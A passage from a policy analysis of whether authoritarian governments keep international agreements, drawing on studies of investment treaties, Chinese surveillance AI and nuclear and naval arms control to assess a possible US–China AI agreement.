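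Secrecy creates another problem, because researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discovers. Suppose democracies and autocracies each break 20% of their promises, but outsiders discover 80% of the democratic breaches and 40% of the autocratic ones. The recorded rates would be 16% and 8%, so autocracies would appear to break their promises half as often. Secrecy should matter little for payment restrictions, which banks and traders notice and which the IMF discusses with its members every year, but it could matter a great deal for a training run inside a guarded data centre.

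The selection that complicates these studies could help negotiators. If governments that plan to cheat avoid strict agreements, a government's willingness to sign one is evidence of its plans. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that Beijing would keep a limit on AI, and that an honest government would be 90% likely to sign. If a dishonest government would be just as likely to sign, a signature should leave their estimate at 30%. If inspections and disclosure made a dishonest government only 20% likely to sign, a signature should raise the estimate to 66%.

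The treaties in these studies suggest that an agreement must impose burdens before or at signing to screen out governments that do not intend to comply. Article VIII attracted governments that had already changed their policies, whereas governments that practised torture also joined the torture convention. An AI agreement would screen better if the parties had to declare their large data centres and admit inspectors before receiving any benefit. However, a later ruler may not share the intentions that led his predecessor to sign, and only the agreement's own constraints, if any, would then bind him.

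## Statistical studies of whether agreements and AI prolong authoritarian rule

Political scientists have tested whether agreements on regional cooperation, investment and torture help authoritarian governments stay in power. Economists have studied whether AI helps such governments suppress protest. None of these studies covers an AI agreement, so predicting the effects of one from them requires combining findings about other agreements with findings about AI.

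### Regional organisations of autocracies

Many autocracies belong to regional organisations made up mostly of other autocracies, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose members are all monarchies. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, Cottiero and Haggard (2022) asked whether belonging to such organisations makes a country less free. For each year, they scored how undemocratic a country's fellow members were, on average, across its regional organisations. They then recorded how the country's own democracy score changed over the next one, three and five years. The study covered 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010.

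Countries with more autocratic partners became less democratic, but the changes were modest. When the partners' score was one standard deviation (1.87 points) worse, the country's own score was 0.07 points lower after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five. Both scores are on a ten-point scale.

Governments that never meant to liberalise may seek out autocratic partners, which would produce the same pattern. Cottiero and Haggard tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each government was to join the more authoritarian organisations, but the correction is only as reliable as their model of why governments join. As they expected, they found no such link among democracies, but the link among autocracies also disappeared when they gave richer partners more weight. Sharing more organisations with Russia was associated with a fall in democracy, while sharing more with China was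 associated with a rise. Those measures were only control variables, but the results are a reason not to assume that every institutional tie to Beijing makes a government more repressive.

To see how the organisations might help their members' rulers, Cottiero and Haggard examined the 29 most authoritarian ones.

| What the organisation does | Number out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Commits members to police cooperation | 24 |
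| Makes fighting terrorism a goal | 23 |
| Has sent observers to members' elections | 20 |
| Gives members grants or loans | 19 |
| Has held joint military exercises | 15 |
| Has intervened militarily in a member state | 12 |
| Treats an attack on one member as an attack on all | 11 |

Police cooperation can mean handing over each other's dissidents, and some election observers exist to approve rigged results. In 2011, when protesters threatened Bahrain's monarchy, Saudi troops entered the country on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council. The council also promised $10 billion each to Bahrain and Oman, and Bahrain's democracy score fell markedly after the intervention. But the 29 organisations include the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which do many other things, and democracies cooperate on policing too. The table therefore shows that members have the means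 to keep each other's rulers in power, but not how often they use them for that purpose.

The study also measures democracy rather than survival, and a ruler can crack down and still fall. *Understanding and Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, a review by IFES, an organisation that supports elections abroad, cites separate work by Debre arguing that regional organisations do help authoritarian regimes survive. The review concludes that autocrats collaborate mainly to protect themselves and are less interested in spreading autocracy for its own sake. It adds that absolute monarchs cooperate intensively through informal agreements, which a list of formal organisations would miss.

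An AI agreement between the United States and China would do almost none of what the table lists, since neither government wants to help the other hold power against its own citizens. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be a closer parallel if most of its members were autocracies and it also dealt with policing.

### Investment treaties and leaders' time in office

A bilateral investment treaty usually lets foreign investors take a government to an international tribunal if they think it has seized their property without compensation. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, argue that these treaties help dictators most, because investors already have some confidence in democratic courts. The extra investment creates jobs and gives the ruler more to share with his supporters. Foreign companies may, for example, go into business with officials'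 relatives.

They tested this on 1,179 leaders in 143 countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1960 to 2013. Their method estimates a hazard, which is the chance that a leader loses office at a given moment after lasting until then. In simplified form:

hazard = baseline × exp(aT + bTD + other causes)

Here T is the logarithm of one plus the number of treaties the leader has signed so far, and D is the country's democracy score, from −10 to 10. They found that a is negative and b is positive, so a treaty lowers the hazard most in the least democratic countries. They report that a first treaty lowers the hazard by 87% in the most autocratic states and has no detectable effect where the democracy score is 5 or more.

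The published coefficients imply a smaller effect. In the fullest model, a is −0.47 and b is 0.04, which implies that a first treaty roughly halves the yearly risk of losing office in the most autocratic states. That is still a large effect. A leader with a 10% chance of losing office each year has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Halving the yearly risk raises the chance of lasting ten years to 60%, and cutting the risk by 87% raises that chance to 88%. One investment treaty is unlikely to do so much, and leaders who sign treaties probably differ in other ways that help them stay in office.

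One such difference is how long leaders expect to stay in power. Autocrats who expect a long reign are more willing to sign investment treaties, so security in office may lead to treaties as well as result from them. Arias and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar leaders and by using an instrumental variable, a factor meant to affect signing without otherwise affecting survival, and their result held. They also found that autocracies' credit ratings improved after signing, while democracies' ratings did not consistently improve, which supports the argument about money.

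Their model also shows how an agreement might entrench a ruler while barely constraining him. Signing does not change how much the government tries to take from investors. Investors come because a tribunal might make the government pay them back, and the ruler gains from their arrival. The results were the same when the researchers counted only treaties with OECD members, so the finding covers deals between democracies and autocracies. It is more relevant to chip sales or data centre construction, which bring in foreign money, than to a mutual limit on training, which might not.

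### The torture convention as a threat to opponents

An agreement might also help a ruler by discouraging his opponents. Hollyer and Rosendorff use this idea to explain why governments that torture sign the United Nations convention against it. Under the convention, officials who torture may face prosecution or extradition if they lose power. A government that signs and goes on torturing therefore shows that it will fight hard to stay in power, and its opponents may decide that resistance is hopeless.

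Among 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, those that signed the treaty had about half the hazard of collapse of otherwise similar regimes that did not. Excluding regimes that had inherited the treaty from a previous government increased the difference to about 65%. In a separate year-by-year analysis, the hazard was about 70–75% lower in the year after signing, but this estimate is imprecise because the analysis included only about 40 collapses.

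Hollyer and Rosendorff warn that these results do not show that signing keeps a regime in power longer. In their theory, the governments that sign are those most determined to stay in power, and they would probably last longer even without signing. Deaths in civil wars fell after governments signed, which fits the idea that opponents became discouraged. Torture seems to have fallen too, perhaps because the governments faced less resistance. If so, a drop in torture would be poor evidence that the treaty had weakened the regime.

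This explanation does not transfer easily to AI. It depends on officials facing personal punishment after they lose power, and the AI agreements under discussion would not normally expose a Chinese official to a foreign court for breaking a limit on AI training. A domestic opponent would therefore have little reason to see the government's signature as a threat.

### Trade agreements and conduct abroad

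Some evidence suggests that agreements can improve an autocracy's behaviour. In *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, Mazumder (2017) studied which states started militarised disputes between 1965 and 1999. Autocracies that were more central in the network of preferential trade agreements, which lower tariffs between their members, started fewer disputes. The link was weaker in more democratic countries. Mazumder argues that trade agreements make closed economies more transparent, so rivals know more about each other and can settle disputes without force. Consistent with this, more central autocracies were more transparent about their economies, and more transparent states started fewer disputes.

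Peaceful governments may join more trade agreements, so membership may not be what makes them peaceful. But even if this finding and the results on investment treaties are both causal, they are compatible, because a trade agreement could make a ruler less aggressive abroad and also bring in money that helps him stay in office. Someone who mainly fears war might accept that trade-off.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

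Other researchers have examined whether AI itself helps authoritarian governments keep control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

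In the quarter after unrest, local security agencies bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had acquired more of the technology later hired fewer police officers, and more of those they hired did skilled desk work.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy the technology where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look ineffective. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police purchases. Weather that usually encourages unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose security agencies already had more facial recognition than in those that had less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which counts against the possibility that places with more technology are just calmer.

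The result is the most direct evidence here that AI helps an authoritarian government. But because agencies bought cameras along with the software, the effect may come from the whole surveillance system. The counts of unrest rely on news reports from a country with censorship, although Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. A fall in local protests also does not show that the regime will last longer, since it has survived thousands of them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

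They also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after winning a first security contract following local unrest, companies were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. China's government can therefore pay for and benefit from better surveillance without any foreign agreement.

### Exports of surveillance AI

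Governments without such an industry have to buy from abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, extended the research to 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For the 100 largest economies, they give the average number of deals per importing country:

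| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, but they are also richer. To allow for this, the researchers compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technology, such as robotics. China's exports of surveillance AI leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points. American exports of surveillance AI showed no such tilt, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology.

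Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy the technology from China in years of unrest. Their purchases did not rise beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the purchases. The same countries' elections became less free and fair at about the same time, but this does not show that the technology was responsible. A frightened government might buy cameras, harass the opposition and restrict the press in the same year, and the cameras might contribute least to the decline in its elections.

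The information about the deals comes mostly from company announcements and news reports, and some of the deals are commercial, such as a German company's security system for a bridge. American companies may not disclose sales to repressive governments, but removing the United States from the comparison changed the results little. The data end in 2021, before today's language models gave governments new ways to read and sort what people write.

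These results are a reason for strict conditions in an agreement on chip sales, because a government that wants to suppress unrest might use imported computing power to do so. But if that government can buy a working surveillance system from China, an American refusal to sell may change the supplier without changing how its police behave.

### What the two sets of studies leave unconnected

An AI agreement can prolong authoritarian rule only if it gives the government something it would otherwise lack, and that thing makes the government harder to remove. Research on investment treaties supports the claim that money makes governments harder to remove, and research on Chinese prefectures partly supports the same claim about technology. Neither shows that an AI agreement would provide money or technology. A hotline would provide neither, so it could benefit the regime only by improving its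 standing. None of these studies isolates the effect of standing, although Cottiero and Haggard treat it as one way regional organisations help their members.

The studies also measure different kinds of survival. If the Chinese Communist Party replaced Xi Jinping, Arias and colleagues would record the end of a leader's rule, even though the party still governed. An agreement could strengthen the party against the public without protecting Xi from other party leaders.

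Gulf monarchs also want one another to survive, whereas an American inspector in a Chinese data centre would work for a government that might prefer a different regime in China. Saddam Hussein's fear of weapons inspectors shows that a ruler can see inspections as a threat to his own safety. Results from organisations of friendly autocracies therefore probably overstate how much an inspected agreement with a rival would help an authoritarian government stay in power.

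### How researchers could test the claim directly

A direct test would compare autocracies that sign AI agreements with similar ones that do not, and sort the agreements by whether they provide chips, impose limits or only state principles. Comparing signatories with all non-signatories would reintroduce selection bias. A better comparison would use differences in timing unrelated to local politics, such as when a backlog at the exporter's licensing office delays chips for some buyers but not others. Researchers could then check whether police purchases rose and protests fell after the chips arrived, and later whether the governments lasted longer.

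The last step would take many years. Suppose each of 40 autocracies has a 4% chance of collapsing each year, and signing an agreement halves that risk for 20 of them. After ten years, about seven non-signers and about four signers would have fallen, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

A survey experiment could test sooner whether an agreement affects support for a government. Researchers would tell a random half of the respondents about the agreement and compare their support for the government with that of the other half. In a country where criticism is dangerous, respondents could say how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which ones. If some lists included an extra statement supporting the government, researchers could use the difference in average counts to estimate the share of people who agreed with it.

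China is a single case, so comparing regimes could not isolate how an agreement affected the Communist Party's rule. Researchers could instead compare Chinese prefectures to see whether police bought more surveillance technology where a deal had made computing power cheaper.

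## Nuclear agreements with authoritarian states

Few agreements have limited a technology that governments thought could decide a war. Most of these agreements concern nuclear weapons, and most had an authoritarian government on at least one side. There are too few to analyze statistically, but the record shows in some detail what each government promised, whether it cheated and, if so, who caught it.

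### The Soviet Union and Russia

The first and most ambitious proposal for nuclear control failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. Its inspectors would search for secret work, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. Baruch's plan would have required them to stop while the United States still had its bombs. A country trailing in AI would face the same problem if the leading country proposed a halt but kept its best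 models until inspectors were in place.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty demanded much less. It limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, cut to one in 1974, so that neither could defend its whole territory. Large early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inland could also help guide interceptors. There were no inspections, and each side monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence.

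In 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, recounts that the Reagan administration did not declare it a violation until 1985, and that the Soviet Union did not admit the breach until 1989. The Soviet government then gave up the radar, which had never gone into service. Dodge attributes the admission to political change in Moscow and gives American pressure little credit. Satellites could therefore detect the violation, but the United States could not get the Soviet Union to admit it for six years.

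The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

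American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The United States raised the matter privately for at least a year before accusing Russia publicly in 2014. According to Dodge, it then waited two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission, while Russia expanded the programme. Russia denied the breach and accused the United States of placing forbidden launchers in Romania. The United States withdrew in 2019. After the inspectors left, an authoritarian government had broken an intrusive agreement that an earlier one had carried out. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that Russian leaders may have come to see the treaty as unfair as the military balance changed. That is a reason to let the parties to a long agreement adjust its limits, though it would not excuse secret cheating.

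New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would respect the numerical limits. Russia committed this breach openly, but without inspections it was harder to tell whether it was also exceeding the limits. The State Department judged with high confidence that Russia did not go far above them in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

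Before the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Petrovics's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) urged the Trump administration to accept and to add some means of verification. The administration let the treaty lapse. It wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which reported in August that the two governments were not discussing the matter. In October the Kremlin called for urgent talks but said that any future talks would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported.

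*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They did not replace the expired limits. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join talks on limits yet. Perkovich notes that of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. So there is no precedent for China, the authoritarian state that matters most for AI, accepting a numerical limit on a weapon it already has.

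### North Korea and the charge of propping up a regime

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from the country's nuclear centre at Yongbyon and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty.

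Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its small reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and the construction of two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to verify the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by about 2003, two modern power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. American officials estimated that without it North Korea could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

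North Korea meanwhile secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, with help from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. American intelligence discovered this. Diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002, and the United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant.

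Critics argued that the agreement rewarded a dictatorship for threatening to build bombs and then helped it stay in power. The timing gives this argument some support. North Korea had lost its cheap Soviet fuel, its founder Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, and a famine soon killed hundreds of thousands of people. Even modest help might have mattered a great deal to a government in that position.

The reactors could not have propped up the regime, because the builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002 and never finished them. The United States spent about $400 million on fuel oil and related costs, or roughly $50 million a year, which was probably less than 1% of the North Korean economy. The oil could heat buildings and run power stations but could not fuel tanks, though it may have freed other fuel for the army. Foreign food aid, which the agreement did not cover, was worth more,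 and China also sent food and fuel. The regime survived the end of the oil shipments, as it had survived the famine, so the oil was not essential to it after 2002, but nobody can show whether it was essential in 1995.

### Iraq, Libya and Syria

The NPT bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects the civilian nuclear material that they declare, but three authoritarian members cheated.

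| Country | What it did | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings near those inspectors regularly visited | Inspectors with much stronger powers searched the country after the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the IAEA adopted broader inspection rules in 1997 |
| Libya | Bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network | British and American intelligence penetrated the network, and officials seized a shipment in 2003 | Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in return for better relations with the West |
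| Syria | Built what the IAEA later called very likely a nuclear reactor, apparently with North Korean help | Israeli intelligence found it | Israel bombed it in 2007, and the IAEA reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 |

Routine inspections did not expose the main programme in any of these countries. Inspectors checked what governments had declared, so governments that wanted to cheat did so elsewhere. The same could happen if inspectors visited only the data centres that a government declared.

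Libya's agreement also bears on whether such agreements entrench dictators. Gaddafi gained money and standing when sanctions ended and Western leaders visited him, but in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. A dictator may therefore refuse an agreement because he expects it to make him easier to remove.

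### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and another at Fordow until Western leaders revealed it in 2009. In 2015 it accepted unusually precise limits in an agreement with six powers and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to enrich with only 5,060 older centrifuges for ten years, and it removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

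Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, used cameras and electronic seals, and could track uranium from the mine onward. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except that it slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to break them openly. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

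On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its ordinary inspection obligations, chiefly because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions in September, and in October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

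The 2015 nuclear deal clearly constrained Iran while it lasted. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium that year and built up a much larger stock after the deal collapsed. The deal also gave the government money. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use about $50 billion of the assets it regained. Critics expected the money to strengthen the regime and its armed allies abroad, but large protests broke out across Iran at the end of 2017, while the deal was in force. So much else changed in those years that neither the money nor the protests shows whether the deal strengthened or weakened the regime's hold on power.

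### Collusion between the superpowers

The NPT has done more to restrain other countries than to restrain the governments that wrote it. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to create it despite being enemies. They argue that the treaty needed to be both a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, and a cartel, in which the superpowers kept the weapons for themselves. Scholars had previously described it as one or the other. The superpowers had to coerce the few countries that would have built bombs whatever others did, and they could do so only because most countries complied willingly.

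Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth ten times the effort of coercing one country. Coercing six holdouts is then worthwhile, but coercing 30 is not. Each superpower also had to restrain its own allies. If Washington had forced its allies to give up the bomb while Moscow armed its own, the American side would have been weaker. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to collude to France and China, which became less obedient allies after getting nuclear weapons. They found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that refused to join the treaty or broke it. In a well-known case of collusion in 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and both superpowers pressed South Africa to abandon it.

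Several scholars review this argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017). Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause. He thinks the Soviet Union cared most about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany, and that the superpowers needed to stabilise their rivalry once each could destroy the other. Julia Macdonald accepts the argument but asks whether it would still work without two dominant powers, and whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

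In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963 and nine have them now, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Coe and Vaynman credit the nonproliferation regime with substantially reducing the number, and statistical work by Fuhrmann and Lupu also suggests that the regime limited the spread.

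The treaty also fixed a hierarchy by recognising as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Two of them were authoritarian at the time. Russia later inherited the Soviet Union's place, as it did on the Security Council. When the members made the treaty permanent in 1995, countries that wanted to tie the extension to progress on disarmament were "decisively defeated", according to *A Subtle Call to Greatness*.

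An AI agreement of this kind would let the United States and China keep their most capable systems while jointly preventing other countries from building similar ones. China could probably accept this more easily than a limit on its own laboratories, since other countries would give up the most. Its compliance would therefore be poor evidence that it would also comply with such a limit.

### Critics and defenders of the record

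The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, has published the most thorough recent criticism. In it, Dodge argues that authoritarian governments care less about compliance than democracies do and break agreements that become inconvenient. He argues that American governments then respond slowly because they have invested political capital in the agreement and do not want to tell voters that it failed. Before the Senate approved New START, the State Department argued that the United States could deter Russian cheating by loading extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later blocked inspections and suspended the treaty, but the United States did not load the extra warheads.

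The dates in Dodge's cases support her claim of slowness, but her explanation is less certain. Ronald Reagan had little enthusiasm for the ABM Treaty, yet his administration took two years to declare the radar a violation. Governments may also delay to protect intelligence sources, consult allies, or keep limits that still restrain the other side. A list of violations cannot show how often authoritarian governments comply.

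In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the same institute, Trachtenberg (2025) argues more broadly that Russia and China want to overturn the present international order, so they do not share the American interest in stability and will not accept meaningful limits. He would keep talking to them without negotiating. Like Dodge, he points out that Soviet offensive forces grew greatly after the ABM Treaty, although American officials had hoped that limiting defences would remove the need for more missiles. By Dodge's count, Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. But the treaty did not limit warheads, so the growth shows that the Americans misjudged Soviet aims, not that the Soviets cheated.

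Rivals can reach an agreement even when their aims differ. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes disarmament, stability and military advantage, and argues that successful agreements have often served several at once. Even if the Soviet Union wanted the ABM Treaty mainly to hold back American technology, it still gave up a nationwide defence of its own.

Defenders of arms control put more weight on the reductions. Perkovich writes that the two superpowers once had about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads and now have roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. He also notes that the Soviet Union corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation and that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it. Inspectors verified the destruction of the intermediate-range missiles and, for a decade, the limits on deployed weapons. But no treaty let them count all the warheads in storage,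 and the end of the Cold War would have led to large cuts anyway. Dodge and Keith Payne, who wrote her foreword, think better relations produce arms control and not the other way round. Perkovich thinks each helps the other. The history fits both views, because relations and agreements improved together in the late 1980s and deteriorated together after 2014.

Democracies have also ended agreements. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat while the United States has tended to withdraw. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Iran deal in 2018, although he judges that the other side was complying both times. It left the INF Treaty after Russia had broken it. Dodge argues that the American system of checks makes secret violations nearly impossible, and Perkovich agrees that states without free media or competing parties may find cheating less risky. Open withdrawal gives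 the other side warning. But it also gives an authoritarian government more reason to keep its weapons programme in reserve, because a later president may cancel whatever it receives for its restraint.

### How nuclear weapons differ from AI

Nuclear treaties mostly counted missiles, bombers and launchers, which satellites and inspectors could see, rather than warheads, which are small enough to hide. Negotiators could similarly count chips and data centres instead of models. But counting fails when a banned object looks like a permitted one. Russia's 9M729 missile closely resembles a shorter-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, and a chip training a forbidden model looks exactly like one running a shopping website.

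A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb. Few companies can make advanced chips, but millions of these chips already exist and China is trying to produce its own. A limit on chips would also need regular tightening as algorithms improved, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

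Seismometers around the world detected North Korea's first nuclear explosion, although it was small. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. It uses a lot of electricity, but so does a data centre's ordinary work, and a laboratory can test the finished model without anyone outside knowing. Monitoring for nuclear tests can also miss a weapons programme, since South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test.

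**Civilian value.** Nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity and needs only low-enriched uranium, so the Iran deal could allow civilian fuel while forbidding material close to weapons grade. Nobody has found a similarly clear line between civilian and military AI, which Vaynman and Volpe place in their "dead zone" for arms control. But civilian uses can also help restore compliance. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught working toward a bomb can return to compliance more easily if it can claim that its programme was always peaceful. Similarly, a government caught in a forbidden training run could call it medical research and stop without admitting that it had cheated.

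**Private developers.** Governments built nuclear arsenals and could order their own laboratories to stop. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government would have to control those companies to keep a promise about their work. A. Q. Khan's network, which supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, shows that people outside a government's official programme can undermine controls. But AI companies also sell and advertise their models, which gives other countries some information about what the models can do.

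How quickly a breach becomes dangerous matters as much as any of these features. A superpower with thousands of warheads could safely argue about one radar for six years because the radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A secret AI project might not leave the other side that much time to respond.

### What a handful of cases can establish

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Iran kept to its enrichment limits for more than three years, so the Soviet Union was not the only authoritarian state to carry out an intrusive agreement. Iraq's nuclear programme shows that regular inspections do not always prevent cheating.

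Estimating how often such agreements work is much harder. Suppose inspectors had succeeded in all of eight similar cases. With a true failure rate of 31%, that would happen by luck about one time in 20. The actual cases are fewer and less alike. They are also not independent, since Khan's network supplied three of the countries, and the Soviet Union and Russia appear repeatedly. Some breaches may also remain undiscovered.

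Most known breaches happened where inspectors had no access: at Krasnoyarsk, in Russia after 2001, and at undeclared sites in Iraq, North Korea and Syria. This suggests that inspections constrain governments at the places they cover. It could also mean that governments admitted inspectors only where they had already decided not to cheat. The Iran deal is the best evidence against the second explanation, because Iran expanded its work at the inspected plants once the deal broke down.

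## Naval, biological, chemical, human rights and cybercrime agreements

A government can leave an agreement openly, break it in secret, or gain standing by joining it. Shortly before Trump met Xi in May 2026, the R Street Institute based much of its case against a binding AI agreement on two earlier treaties. It argued that Japan had left the 1922 naval limits at the expense of the powers that kept to them, and that the Soviet Union had secretly built biological weapons despite the 1972 ban. These examples support its conclusion only if the treaties caused the disadvantage to the countries that complied.

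### Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, partly to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", according to its preamble (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. According to the U.S. Navy, these limits were below existing levels, so most signatories scrapped many ships. The treaty also barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which kept the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines.

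The UK Parliament's treaty record shows that Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The notice took effect two years later. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty".

Under the treaty's terms, one power's notice ended the limits for all five. This differs from R Street's account, in which a country leaves and builds as it likes "while former partners remain constrained". Britain, France and the United States did sign a weaker treaty in 1936 that restricted the size of new battleships and their guns, but they used its escape clauses within about two years, when Japan would not disclose what it was building.

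Japan got a head start by beginning to design the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, before the old limits expired. But the ship took four years to build, and the United States could outbuild Japan once Congress funded the ships. When Japan's delegates walked out of the last naval talks in January 1936, American and British leaders were confident of winning a race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They were right, but the race helped to bring on a war. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70%. Japan's navy had roughly 70% of American tonnage in 1941, and its planners estimated that this would fall to about 30% by 1944, which gave them a reason to attack early.

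The United States would probably not have been stronger without the treaty either. Congress, the public and most presidents did not want to pay for the large programme that the navy had planned in 1916. Even if the United States had completed it, Japan would probably have built more than the 60% of American battleship strength that the treaty allowed, though it might have run out of money first, since its navy was taking about a third of the national budget in 1921. The ban on Pacific fortifications formally limited the Americans, but Congress was unlikely to fund the bases anyway.

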